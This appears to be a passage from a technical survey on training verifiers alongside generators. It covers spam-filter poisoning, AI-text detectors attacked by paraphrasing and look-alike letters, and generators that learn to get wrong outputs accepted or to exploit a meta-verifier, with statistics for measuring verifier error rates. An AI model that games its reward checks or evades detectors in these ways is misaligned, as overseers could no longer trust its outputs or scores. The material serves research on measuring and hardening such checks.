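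A more precise attack can block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues sent 300 messages containing words that the attacker guessed would appear in the target. Guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change the verdict on 60% of the 20 target emails.

### Why poisoning matters in self-play

Nelson and colleagues' attacker wrote 1% of the training messages. In self-play, the generator usually writes a far larger share. In Kirchner and colleagues' helpful-and-sneaky game, for example, it wrote every solution the verifier trained on.

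A generator rewarded for acceptance is not directly trained to make the verifier reject correct outputs, but it could do so by accident. To get wrong outputs accepted, it may copy features of correct ones, such as a clear layout or a final check of the answer. If the verifier then trains on these outputs, correctly labeled as wrong, it may learn to treat those features as signs of error. Its FNR would then rise, as the false alarms of SpamBayes did. This is an inference from the spam experiment, and the strength of the effect would depend on how many correct outputs with the same features the verifier also trains on. Still, it shows that correct labels alone do not make the generator's outputs safe training data.

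One of two defences that Nelson and colleagues tried was to train the filter with and without each new message and discard the message if it caused too many errors on a separate labelled set. This caught every dictionary message and discarded no ordinary spam, but the test was easy because the training sets held only 20 emails, so a single bad message stood out. The defence failed against the attack on one particular email, because that email arrived later and the labelled set did not represent it. In self-play, the same check would need labelled outputs that cover whatever the generator produces next.

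The second defence adjusts the thresholds to the latest scores. It stopped SpamBayes from marking legitimate mail as spam, but SpamBayes then labelled almost all real spam "unsure", even when the attacker wrote only 1% of the messages. Someone who checked only the legitimate mail would have thought the defence worked.

### RADAR

Spam filters rarely train against an opponent that also learns, but *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trains a detector of machine-written text this way. It uses three language models. The first writes the machine text and stays fixed. The second, the paraphraser, rewrites that text to make it look human. The third, the detector, tries to tell machine text from human text.

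Hu and colleagues took 160,000 web documents written by people and had the fixed model continue the opening of each one. The paraphraser rewrites these continuations, and its reward is the probability the detector assigns to "human". The detector then trains on the human documents, the original continuations and the paraphrases, with the machine texts given half weight because there are two for each human document. The two steps repeat until the detector stops improving on a validation set. The labels are always correct because, as in a GAN, they record only whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

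Hu and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. The figures below are averages over text from eight language models and four datasets.

| Detector | No paraphrasing | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5-Turbo as paraphraser |
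|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank (how predictable the words are) | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy (how uncertain a model is about each next word) | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR lost a little performance on ordinary machine text but gained a lot on paraphrases, including those by a model not used in its training. It did best against the paraphraser it had trained with, as malware detectors did against familiar attacks. The log-rank detector scored well below 0.5 against both paraphrasers, meaning it tended to rate paraphrased machine text as more human than human writing.

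RADAR's performance varied more across kinds of writing. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases, it scored 0.955 on news but 0.763 on essays by non-native speakers of English. Performance also depended on which model generated the machine text used in training. A detector trained on text from Vicuna-7B kept 95% of the achievable AUROC on text from LLaMA-7B, while one trained on LLaMA-7B text kept only 68% on Vicuna-7B text.

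An AUROC, like the rankings in Kirchner and colleagues' game, gives no error rate, so the main results do not show how many human writers RADAR would wrongly flag.

### What RAID found

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) independently tested RADAR and 11 other detectors on more than six million texts, written by 11 language models and covering eight kinds of writing. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts, then measured the share of machine texts it caught. They could not get ZeroGPT's false alarm rate below 16.9%, and few detectors worked at all at rates below 1%.

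At this threshold RADAR caught 70.9% of machine texts, which gives a J of about 0.66. The 5% false positive rate is a setting rather than a finding about RADAR, and finding the threshold that produces it took thousands of texts known to be human. Someone who uses a detector at its default threshold on a different kind of writing cannot assume the same rate. Even 5% would be high for a teacher whose students mostly write their own essays, because many of the flagged essays would be human-written, just as many malware alarms are false when malware is rare. Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors to punish people.

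RADAR's detection rate also varied widely around this average. It caught 88.6% of texts by GPT-3 but only 51.4% of those by one of the Cohere models. It caught 99.9% of news articles by ChatGPT and GPT-4, but under 1% of film reviews by the same two models. If it flagged about 5% of human-written reviews, its J for film reviews by these models was negative. Dugan and colleagues found that detectors generally do better on the models and kinds of writing in their training data, and RADAR had this limitation despite its adversarial training.

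The results on deliberate attacks are more favourable. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each of five detectors caught, with the false alarm rate still at 5%.

| Detector | No attack | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% |
| RoBERTa-large trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 21.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
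| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 9.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% |

No attack in the table lowered RADAR's score by more than 11.6 points, although it had trained only against paraphrasing. The detector in the second row is the most useful comparison because it and RADAR's detector both started from RoBERTa-large. It had no adversarial training, and it lost 35 points when the attacker replaced some letters with similar-looking ones from other alphabets. The comparison is imperfect because the two detectors also trained on different machine-written text.

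RADAR also detected text from unusual generation settings more reliably than most detectors. On news, its lowest detection rate was 40.3%, for text Mistral generated with random sampling and a penalty on repeated words. Binoculars detected 0.1% in the same setting, and the lowest rates for three other leading detectors were between 0% and 14%.

Smaller losses did not always mean higher detection rates. Binoculars and Originality both caught more paraphrased text than RADAR, even though RADAR had trained against paraphrasing. GPTZero, a commercial detector whose training data are not public, was about as robust as RADAR overall. The evidence therefore favours adversarial training for avoiding sudden collapse under attack, but not for producing the best detector for a particular attack.

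RAID's attackers were also weaker than a generator trained by self-play. Each altered a text once, without any information about the detector, whereas a generator in training learns from thousands of the detector's verdicts. The figures date from 2024, when GPT-4 was among the newest models in the benchmark, so they do not establish RADAR's error rates on text from later models.

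## Language-model verifiers trained alongside their generators

RADAR's detector learned from labels of each text's origin, which took no extra work to collect. A verifier that judges mathematics or facts needs labels of correctness, and systems that train such verifiers alongside their generators get these labels in different ways. The source of the labels limits which errors the verifier can learn to avoid and determines how easily its developers can measure the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

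### Labels from an answer key

*RL Tango* updates its generator and verifier in turns and, like Kirchner and colleagues' game, uses an answer key. The verifier receives a reward of 1 when its final verdict agrees with the key, and up to 0.8 more for following the required format. It first trains alone for 40 updates to learn the format and reach reasonable accuracy, then gets one update for every three of the generator's.

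The generator's update combines two advantages:

advantage = (1 − α) × advantage from the answer key + α × advantage from the verifier's step verdicts.

With GRPO, α falls from 0.1 to 0.001, partly to limit reward hacking late in training. The verifier therefore influences the generator mostly at the start, and its later errors have little effect.

The remedy for a verifier that rejects everything also relies on the key. *RL Tango* weights correct and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their numbers. If one solution in ten is correct, each correct solution counts three times as much as each wrong one. The wrong solutions then have three times the total weight of the correct ones instead of nine times, so training still favours rejection, but less strongly.

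Besides the F1 curve from training, *RL Tango* gives the final verifier's F1 scores on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with annotated mistakes. ProcessBench defines F1 as the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on wrong ones. The verifier scored 53.1 on grade-school problems and 36.3 on Omni-MATH, one of the two hardest subsets. A score of 36.3 could come from a verifier that is far too lenient, with 90% accuracy on correct solutions and 23% on wrong ones, or from one that is far too strict, with those accuracies reversed.

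Checking a verdict against an answer key doesn't reveal whether the verifier reached it for good reasons. In one published example, the generator counts the integers n for which a certain square root is real, and gets 1,000. The correct answer is 901, so the verifier is right to reject the solution. But the verifier's own count, 899, is also wrong, and it rejects one harmless step because it mistakes a range of values of log n for a range of values of n. In training, the verifier would earn the full reward for correctness with this verdict, and the generator would lose reward for the harmless step.

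The researchers measured the step verdicts on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, because a program can compute the correct result of every step. F1 rose for both step and final verdicts when the generator and verifier trained together. The verifier soon stopped improving when the generator was frozen. When the verifier was frozen instead, F1 still shifted because the generator's outputs changed, and the generator ended up less accurate than one trained without a verifier.

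### Labels from a majority vote

Pan and colleagues use one model in both roles and no answer key. For each question, a round of their system, CoVerRL, runs as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most frequent answer becomes the label.
2. Acting as the verifier, the model judges up to eight of the solutions that give this answer. Unless more than half of the verdicts are acceptances, the algorithm drops the question.
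3. The model judges a solution with the least frequent answer the same number of times.
4. For each solution it rejected, the model writes six revisions.
5. A GRPO update rewards solutions and revisions that reach the majority answer. It also rewards verdicts that accept the majority answer or reject the rarest one.

When the majority is wrong, the second step rewards the verifier for accepting the shared mistake. If the verifier rejects it, the question is dropped and the verifier earns nothing for being right. The verifier can learn to reject shared mistakes only indirectly, from practice on the rare answers. About 10% of the verifier's rewards were wrong for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 13% for Qwen2.5-7B.

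The verifier improved nonetheless. Pan and colleagues report both error rates during training for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, measured against true answers that the model never saw. The share of wrong answers that the filter removed rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, so the FPR fell from about 0.78 to just over 0.50. The FNR, which they call the false positive rate, stayed near 0.05. Youden's index, J, rose from about 0.17 to 0.45. The filter did worse on questions where more than a fifth of the solutions agreed, and still passed about 60% of wrong answers on them after 100 steps.

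These rates help explain the quality of the labels. If the vote is right on 70% of questions, a filter with the initial rates leaves labels that are 74% correct, close to the 75% that Pan and colleagues report early in training. With the later rates, 82% of the labels would be correct, but they report 88%, so the vote itself must have improved too, to about 79%.

For other models they report only the accuracy of the verdicts, which follows from the two rates and the share of correct solutions, c:

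accuracy = c × TPR + (1 − c) × (1 − FPR).

The true positive rate (TPR) must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the possible values of the FPR. The table gives these limits for Qwen2.5-7B after training, on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions (GPQA), assuming that the verdicts concern the model's first attempts.

| Benchmark | Share correct (c) | Accuracy of verdicts | Possible FPR |
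|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.768 | 0.865 | 0 to 0.58 |
| AMC | 0.476 | 0.709 | 0 to 0.56 |
| GPQA | 0.362 | 0.584 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| AIME24 | 0.146 | 0.588 | 0.31 to 0.48 |

The highest accuracy, on MATH500, barely constrains the FPR because few of the solutions were wrong. Most of the AIME24 solutions were wrong, so the limits on the FPR are much closer together. By the same calculation, the FPR on AIME24 was between 0.86 and 0.92 before training, so the verifier clearly became better at rejecting wrong solutions.

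Pan and colleagues also tracked both rates in a system that failed. They combined majority-vote labels with PAG, an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work, without balancing the two kinds of example. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the verifier came to reject almost everything. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and first-attempt accuracy also collapsed. The verifier's FPR was close to 0, so it would have looked excellent if judged by FPR alone.

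### Labels from experts, then from the verifier

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with expert grades. Mathematical experts graded model-written proofs of competition problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the grade. If the format is right, its reward is

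1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|.

This formula penalizes leniency and strictness equally. The verifier receives the same penalty for giving 0.5 to a worthless proof as for giving 0.5 to a perfect one.

The verifier could also earn full reward by predicting a low grade correctly and inventing faults to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms, trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the same meta-verifier measured that quality, so part of the rise could come from criticisms that exploit its errors, just as acceptance rose in Zhou's self-play experiment while accuracy did not. Shao and colleagues also report that the verifier predicted grades as accurately as before,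 but they do not give the accuracy.

The generator then trains with GRPO. The verifier's grade for the proof makes up 76% of its reward, and the rest depends on how well the generator assesses its own proof. As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for experts to find, and an automatic procedure gradually took over the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
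3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade survive this check, that grade becomes the label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or out of the dataset.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no rate of agreement. Repeating the analysis helps catch faults that the verifier misses at random, but a fault it misses every time produces a label of 1, which trains the verifier to accept that fault.

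Their search for competition proofs has the same limit. It runs for up to 16 rounds and stops early if a proof passes all 64 of the verifier's checks. If the checks are independent, a wrong proof with a 50% chance of passing each one would almost never pass all 64, but one with a 99% chance would do so about half the time.

Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and found 20 of the problems fully solved. The proofs for those 20 had all passed the 64 checks, and on the other four problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. This is encouraging, but four problems are too few to estimate a false positive rate. Even if the verifier had rejected all four proofs, a rate of 0.5 would remain plausible.

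### Labels from the generator's instructions

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, train a detector of hallucinations, meaning claims that a source document contradicts or does not support. The detector is the verifier, and it makes a false positive when it accepts a hallucinated response. The detector first trains on examples with human labels, and the generator starts from the same base model. Each round then has two stages:

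1. The detector stays fixed while the generator trains. Given a question and a document, the generator has instructions to write a hallucinated answer. The detector judges the answer ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of these judgements that miss the hallucination, or 0 if all ten miss it.
2. The generator stays fixed while the detector trains on a balanced mixture of hallucinated answers and faithful ones from the base model. It earns 1 for each verdict that matches the label.

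The label "hallucinated" comes from the generator's instructions, which the generator does not always follow. A faithful response can earn a high reward because the detector correctly finds nothing wrong with it. Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the response omits the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. They also penalise refusals and empty replies.

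When they removed the first safeguard as a test, the average reward reached 1.0, and none of ten hand-checked answers was a hallucination. With all the safeguards in place, nine out of ten were. A sample of ten is large enough to reveal a complete failure but too small to measure the remaining label noise, since the true share of hallucinations with all the safeguards could be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

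The rule about ten misses removes many mislabelled faithful answers, which the detector would never flag. It also removes any real hallucination that the detector misses every time, because the training set for the second stage contains only answers that earn a reward. The detector therefore gets no direct training on its most consistent errors.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written responses with human labels. They report recall and precision for detecting hallucinations, so the FPR is 1 minus recall. The FNR also depends on how many responses were faithful, but its relative change does not, because on a fixed test set the number of faithful responses wrongly flagged is proportional to recall × (1 − precision) / precision. The table compares a detector trained with reinforcement learning on human labels with the detector after three rounds of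 self-play.

| Task | FPR before | FPR after | Relative change in FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.325 | 0.237 | +45% |
| Summarisation | 0.392 | 0.363 | +3% |
| Describing structured data | 0.389 | 0.228 | +54% |

The detector missed fewer hallucinations but flagged more faithful responses on two of the three tasks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more responses in general. In a version that gives verdicts without written reasoning, one round on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the false positive rate on every task and changed the false negative rate by only −6% to +17%.

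Two detectors with similar F1 scores can miss very different shares of hallucinated responses. After three rounds, the detector's average F1 was 74.3, and GPT-4o's was 74.5 when it wrote out its reasoning, but the detector missed 28% of the hallucinated responses while GPT-4o missed 17%.

People labelled the test responses, so these rates do not depend on the training labels. However, the rates were measured on hallucinations in ordinary model responses, and the trained generator's hallucinations should be harder to detect.

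Further training on the same kind of hallucination can make a detector worse. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 tests of factual support, a detector's F1 rose from 82.5 to 83.3 after one round of training against an untrained generator, then fell to 73.6 after a second. When the generator was also trained in both rounds, the detector's F1 rose to 83.8 and then 84.4.

### An outside check on each objection

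*RLAC* (2025) limits its verifier, called the critic, to naming one specific fault, such as a false claim in a biography or a test case that a program will fail. An external validator then checks only that point, comparing the claim with Wikipedia or running the test. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train with direct preference optimization (DPO).

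If the validator makes no mistakes, a correct output always passes, so the FNR is 0. A wrong output passes whenever the critic objects to a point that is actually correct. By round 16, about 60% of the critic's objections to biographies failed. In the same set of experiments, eight-sentence biographies still contained nearly five false claims on average after training, so almost every biography probably contained an error. The FPR would then be about 0.6 and J about 0.4. By the earlier theory, a J of 0.4 is enough for the generator to learn from, even though the critic usually fails to identify an error.

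When the researchers froze the critic, the share of failed objections rose quickly to about 81%. For programs, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. This comparison favours continued training. Better programs have fewer errors to find, which could explain part of the fall, but the programs improved more with the critic that kept training.

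The critic's value depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims in the biographies fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. The validator for programs is also imperfect because it relies on a simulated solution that may contain mistakes.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses a fixed formal verifier rather than a learned one. One such verifier, Verus, handles part of the Rust programming language. In each round, the system proposes formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do. A solver writes the programs and any proof annotations they need, and the verifier returns 1 if a program provably meets its specification and 0 if not. These results train the solver and guide the next round of proposals.

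The generator cannot change the formal verifier's errors by learning to be more persuasive. Unless the verifier has a bug, its false-positive rate relative to the specification is 0. But a specification may not capture what its author wanted. If a specification for sorting requires only ascending output, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The verifier also rejects correct programs whose proof annotations are incomplete, so its false-negative rate for working programs may be high.

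Self-trained verification, a method from May 2026, instead trains a verifier by showing it reference solutions. Developers who have such solutions can keep some out of training and use them to label a test set. If the verifier won't have references when it is deployed, it shouldn't see them during the test.

### Which error rates the papers report

The table compares the trained verifiers whose results appear above.

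| System | Source of labels | Verifier's reward | Published measure of verdicts | Whose outputs, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | Answer key | Agreement with the key, plus format | F1 | Current generator's, during training; ProcessBench solutions, afterwards |
| Pan and colleagues | Majority vote | Agreement with the vote, plus format | FPR and FNR for one model; accuracy for three | Current generator's, during training; benchmark attempts, before and after |
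| Shao and colleagues | Experts, later an automatic procedure | Closeness to the grade, times the quality of the criticism | Quality of criticisms; no error rates | Held-out proofs, before and after adding the meta-verifier |
| Yang and colleagues | Generator's instructions, with safeguards | Agreement with the label | Recall and precision, which give the FPR | Other models' responses, after each round |
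| *RLAC* | External validator | Naming a real fault | Share of objections that succeed or fail | Current generator's, during training |

Researchers may have measured error rates that they did not report. *RL Tango* does not report the two error rates, but its researchers could have calculated them from the answer key. Shao and colleagues evidently measured how well their verifier predicted grades, since they say its accuracy did not change. They could also calculate separate error rates from their expert grades, after deciding whether a grade of 0.5 counts as acceptance.

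Calculating an FPR for whole biographies in *RLAC* would require checking every claim in them. The method was designed to avoid this during training, but the researchers did check every claim to score the final biographies, so they could have calculated the rate at the end of training. Yang and colleagues could calculate the FNR directly from RAGTruth's labels. Measuring the FPR on their own generator's hallucinations would take more work, because someone would have to confirm that each answer was a hallucination. The missing error rates are not evidence that any of the verifiers performed badly.

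### What the generator's scores show about the verifier

Pan and colleagues published both of the verifier's error rates alongside the generator's progress, and their results show that a generator can improve with a poor verifier. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average accuracy on four benchmarks reached 36.9%, compared with 33.1% for plain majority voting, even though the verifier's filter still passed about half of the wrong majority answers. The average was 34.6% without the filter. It was 34.4% with the filter but a standard limit on how far each update can raise an output's probability, so the choice of limit affected the score about as much as the filter did.

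A generator can even score better when trained against a worse verifier. *RLAC* measures biographies by FactScore, the share of their claims that are correct. The generator trained against the frozen critic scored 0.825, while the one trained against the improving critic scored 0.817. The generator with the higher score had learned to make fewer claims, about 22 per biography instead of 26, and it made fewer correct claims in total. FactScore was also the validator during training, so it would not reveal the validator's own errors.

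In some of Shao and colleagues' experiments, the final verifier also scored the generator's proofs. Those scores could rise because the proofs got better or because the generator produced faults that the verifier misses. The expert-graded competition results avoid this problem and are strong evidence that the whole system can write correct proofs. They are weaker evidence about the verifier's false-positive rate, because the experts saw only the highest-scoring proofs and the system solved most of those problems.

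Benchmark scores are the best evidence about a verifier when the runs being compared differ only in the verifier, as they nearly do in *RL Tango*. Trained with GRPO, its generator averaged 37.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with the answer key alone and 46.1% with the verifier added. Since a frozen, inaccurate verifier did harm in the letter task, this gain suggests that the trained verifier's step verdicts helped more than they misled. The gain does not show how many wrong steps the verifier accepted, and the answer key would have limited the damage from those errors. On AIME 2025, one of the five benchmarks, the reported rise from 10% to 20% is three more problems out of 30.

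If the generator's reward did not use an answer key, a gain over a matched run would be stronger evidence that J was positive on average during training. It still would not show that the FPR was low, since Rad and colleagues' generator improved with an FPR of 0.7.

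## Estimating the two rates from a labelled sample

A few hundred labelled outputs can give useful estimates of a verifier's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), which benchmark scores and training logs do not determine. The outputs must come from the current generator, and the labels must come from a source of ground truth, such as experts or an answer key.

### Why rejected outputs need labels too

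Developers tend to check the outputs that the verifier accepted, because those are the ones they will use. Suppose a verifier accepts 9,000 of 10,000 outputs. The developer labels a random 200 of the accepted outputs and finds 30 wrong, so precision is about 85% and about 1,350 accepted outputs are wrong. The FPR is 1,350 divided by the total number of wrong outputs, which the developer can't estimate without also labelling some rejected outputs. It could be anywhere from about 57%, if all 1,000 rejected outputs are wrong, to 100%, if none are.

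The developer then labels 200 rejected outputs and finds that 60 were correct. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives these estimates:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7,650 | 1,350 | 9,000 |
| Rejected | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total | 7,950 | 2,050 | 10,000 |

The verifier judges 8,350 of the 10,000 outputs correctly (7,650 + 700), so its accuracy is 83.5%. Its FNR is 300/7,950, or 3.8%, but its FPR is 1,350/2,050, or 66%, so J is only 0.30.

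Without this scaling, the 400 labels would give an FPR of 30/170, or 18%, because rejected outputs make up half of the labels but only a tenth of all outputs. Medical researchers face the same problem, which statisticians call verification bias, when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that works like the scaling above. It assumes that, within each group, the choice of outputs to label does not depend on whether they are correct. Random selection ensures this, but picking outputs that look suspicious does not. Labellers also should not see the verifier's verdict, because it could influence them.

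Sampling the two groups separately also saves labels. A random sample of all 10,000 outputs would contain few rejected ones, so the developer would need about 1.8 times as many labels to estimate the FPR equally well.

### Confidence limits

Of 200 labelled outputs that the verifier accepted, 30 were wrong, so we estimate that 15% of accepted outputs are wrong. The exact 95% binomial interval runs from about 10% to 21%. It contains every true percentage for which the chance of seeing 30 or more wrong outputs and the chance of seeing 30 or fewer are both at least 2.5%.

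The FPR depends on the share of wrong outputs in both the accepted and rejected groups, so its interval must account for sampling error in both samples. A standard approximation gives intervals of 58% to 73% for the FPR and 3.1% to 4.7% for the FNR. Most of the uncertainty about the FPR comes from the accepted sample. Labelling 310 accepted and 90 rejected outputs would narrow the FPR interval by about two percentage points but widen the FNR interval by about 50%.

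The exact interval applies directly to the FPR when a developer collects outputs known to be wrong and counts how many the verifier accepts. If it accepts none, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the FPR below about 3 divided by the number of wrong outputs, with 95% confidence. For 300 wrong outputs, the limit is 1%, because a verifier with an FPR of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of rejecting all 300. One acceptance among the 300 would raise the limit to 1.6%.

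This works only if all 300 outputs are wrong. Finding no errors in a sample of accepted outputs limits only the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose the developer had found no errors in the 200 labelled outputs that the verifier accepted and only 10 in the 200 it rejected. Up to 1.5% of all accepted outputs, or about 134, could still be wrong, compared with about 50 of all rejected outputs. The FPR could therefore be as high as 73%.

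Showing that a verifier has a low FPR on a good generator takes many labels, because few of the generator's outputs are wrong. If 95% of outputs are correct, a random sample needs about 6,000 labelled outputs to include 300 wrong ones.

### Several outputs from the same prompt

The intervals above treat every label as independent evidence. But GRPO samples several outputs per prompt, and a verifier that misjudges one of them often misjudges the others. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, all written by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a loss of information:

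design effect = 1 + (outputs per prompt − 1) × correlation.

With eight labels per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.53, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71. Eight labels from one prompt are therefore equivalent to 8/4.71, or 1.7, independent labels, and 800 labels from 100 prompts are equivalent to about 170. An interval that ignored the correlation would be less than half as wide as it should be.

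The correlation may come from a shared answer format or from the difficulty of the prompt, and Xin does not separate the two. Which one it is matters for reward corrections that assume independent errors, but not for sampling, because either cause makes a second label from the same prompt less informative than the first.

The 0.53 comes from a single preprint and is not a safe default for developers. Xin calculated the errors from rule-based verdicts and answer keys, without using the human labels collected for another part of the study. The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. In an incomplete run with a 7B model, it was 0.66 overall. These figures cover both kinds of error, so the correlation among wrong outputs only, which is the one that matters for the FPR, could be different.

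The simplest solution is to label one output per prompt. Spreading the labels over many prompts works almost as well. If the 10,000 outputs in the example came from 1,250 prompts, most outputs in a random sample of 400 would be the only one from their prompt, and the design effect would be about 1.15. If a sample contains many outputs per prompt, a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts instead of single outputs gives a confidence interval that accounts for the correlation between outputs from the same prompt.

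### Recovering accuracy from the acceptance rate

With both error rates measured, a developer can estimate how many later outputs are correct from the verdicts alone. Solving the acceptance equation for the share of correct outputs gives

share correct = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It is the same calculation as Cai and colleagues' backward correction, applied to an average instead of a single reward. In the example, it gives (0.90 − 0.659)/0.304, or 79.5%, which matches the table. If the verifier accepted 93% of the next batch, the formula would give 89%.

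That second estimate assumes the error rates have not changed. If accuracy had stayed at 79.5% while the FPR rose from 66% to 80%, the verifier would also accept 93%, and the correction would show a ten-point gain that did not exist. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the FPR rose by more than that.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction whenever a language model scores another model's answers. The raw acceptance rate is too high when the true accuracy is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when it is above. In the example, that threshold is about 95%, so the acceptance rate flatters all but the very best generators. Lee and colleagues also give the variance of the corrected estimate:

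variance = [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − c)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + c² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²,

where A is the acceptance rate over n unlabelled outputs, c is the share correct, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled wrong and correct outputs. They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the first estimates to decide how to divide the rest.

Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term. Because the formula divides by J², it is useless when J is small. The table assumes that half of the outputs are correct, the TPR is 0.9, the developer has labelled 200 wrong and 200 correct outputs, and the number of verdicts is unlimited.

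| FPR | J | 95% margin of error for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | ±6 points |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | ±19 points |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | ±65 points |

In the bottom row, the interval covers every possible accuracy. When J is exactly zero, the acceptance rate contains no information about accuracy.

Small errors in the assumed rates also have a larger effect on the estimated accuracy as J shrinks. Zhou's judge had a J of 0.059 after self-play, when about 20% of answers were correct. An error of one percentage point in its FPR would shift the estimated accuracy by about 14 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of measured error rates for several models can bias the comparison between them, since a judge's error rates may differ from model to model. The same bias can affect comparisons between successive versions of a generator in self-play.

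*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a classifier that looked for similar pairs across different reviewers. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J was about 0.84. Even with a classifier this good, the formula gives a negative estimate when the classifier flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs, and the researchers then set the estimate to zero. They list as a limitation their assumption that the error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs. One way to relax this assumption is to measure the rates separately for different kinds of output, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds into its estimate.

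### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference does not require the error rates to stay constant. The developer labels a small random sample of the current outputs and uses it to correct the average verdict on the rest:

share correct = average verdict on unlabelled outputs + average of (true label − verdict) on labelled outputs.

In the example, the first average would be 0.90 and the second about −0.105, which again gives 79.5%. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the verifier is. If the verdicts mainly add noise, the developer can give them less weight.

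The benefit of the verdicts depends on ρ, their correlation with the true labels. With unlimited verdicts and the best weighting, n labels are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone, where ρ² = J² × c(1 − c) / [A(1 − A)]. In the example, ρ² is 0.17, so 9,600 extra verdicts would make 400 labels as informative as at most 480 labels alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that is right on average can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The verifier in the example is slightly more accurate (83.5%) than the generator (79.5%), so the theorem does not cover it, but the saving is still small. In experiments on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.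 Self-play is often less favourable, because one model may play both roles or the generator may become more accurate than its verifier.

Dorner and colleagues also show why high agreement with ground truth is not enough. If a judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, its acceptance rate can still be up to ten points too high or too low. Two models would have to differ by more than 20 points for us to reliably tell from their acceptance rates which is better. In an extreme case, the ranking reverses. Suppose a classifier grades several better classifiers on yes-or-no questions, and each of them correctly answers all the questions the grader would, plus some others. The grader marks those additional correct answers wrong, so the best classifier gets the lowest score.

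Prediction-powered inference, as used here, estimates the generator's accuracy. To learn the verifier's FPR, the developer still needs enough labelled wrong outputs.

### Estimates without labels

Some methods try to infer error rates from how several verifiers agree and disagree. The best known is Dawid and Skene's, from 1979. It can start with the majority vote as a guess at the true labels and estimate each verifier's error rates against that guess. It then recalculates how likely each output is to be correct, giving more weight to the verifiers that seem more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

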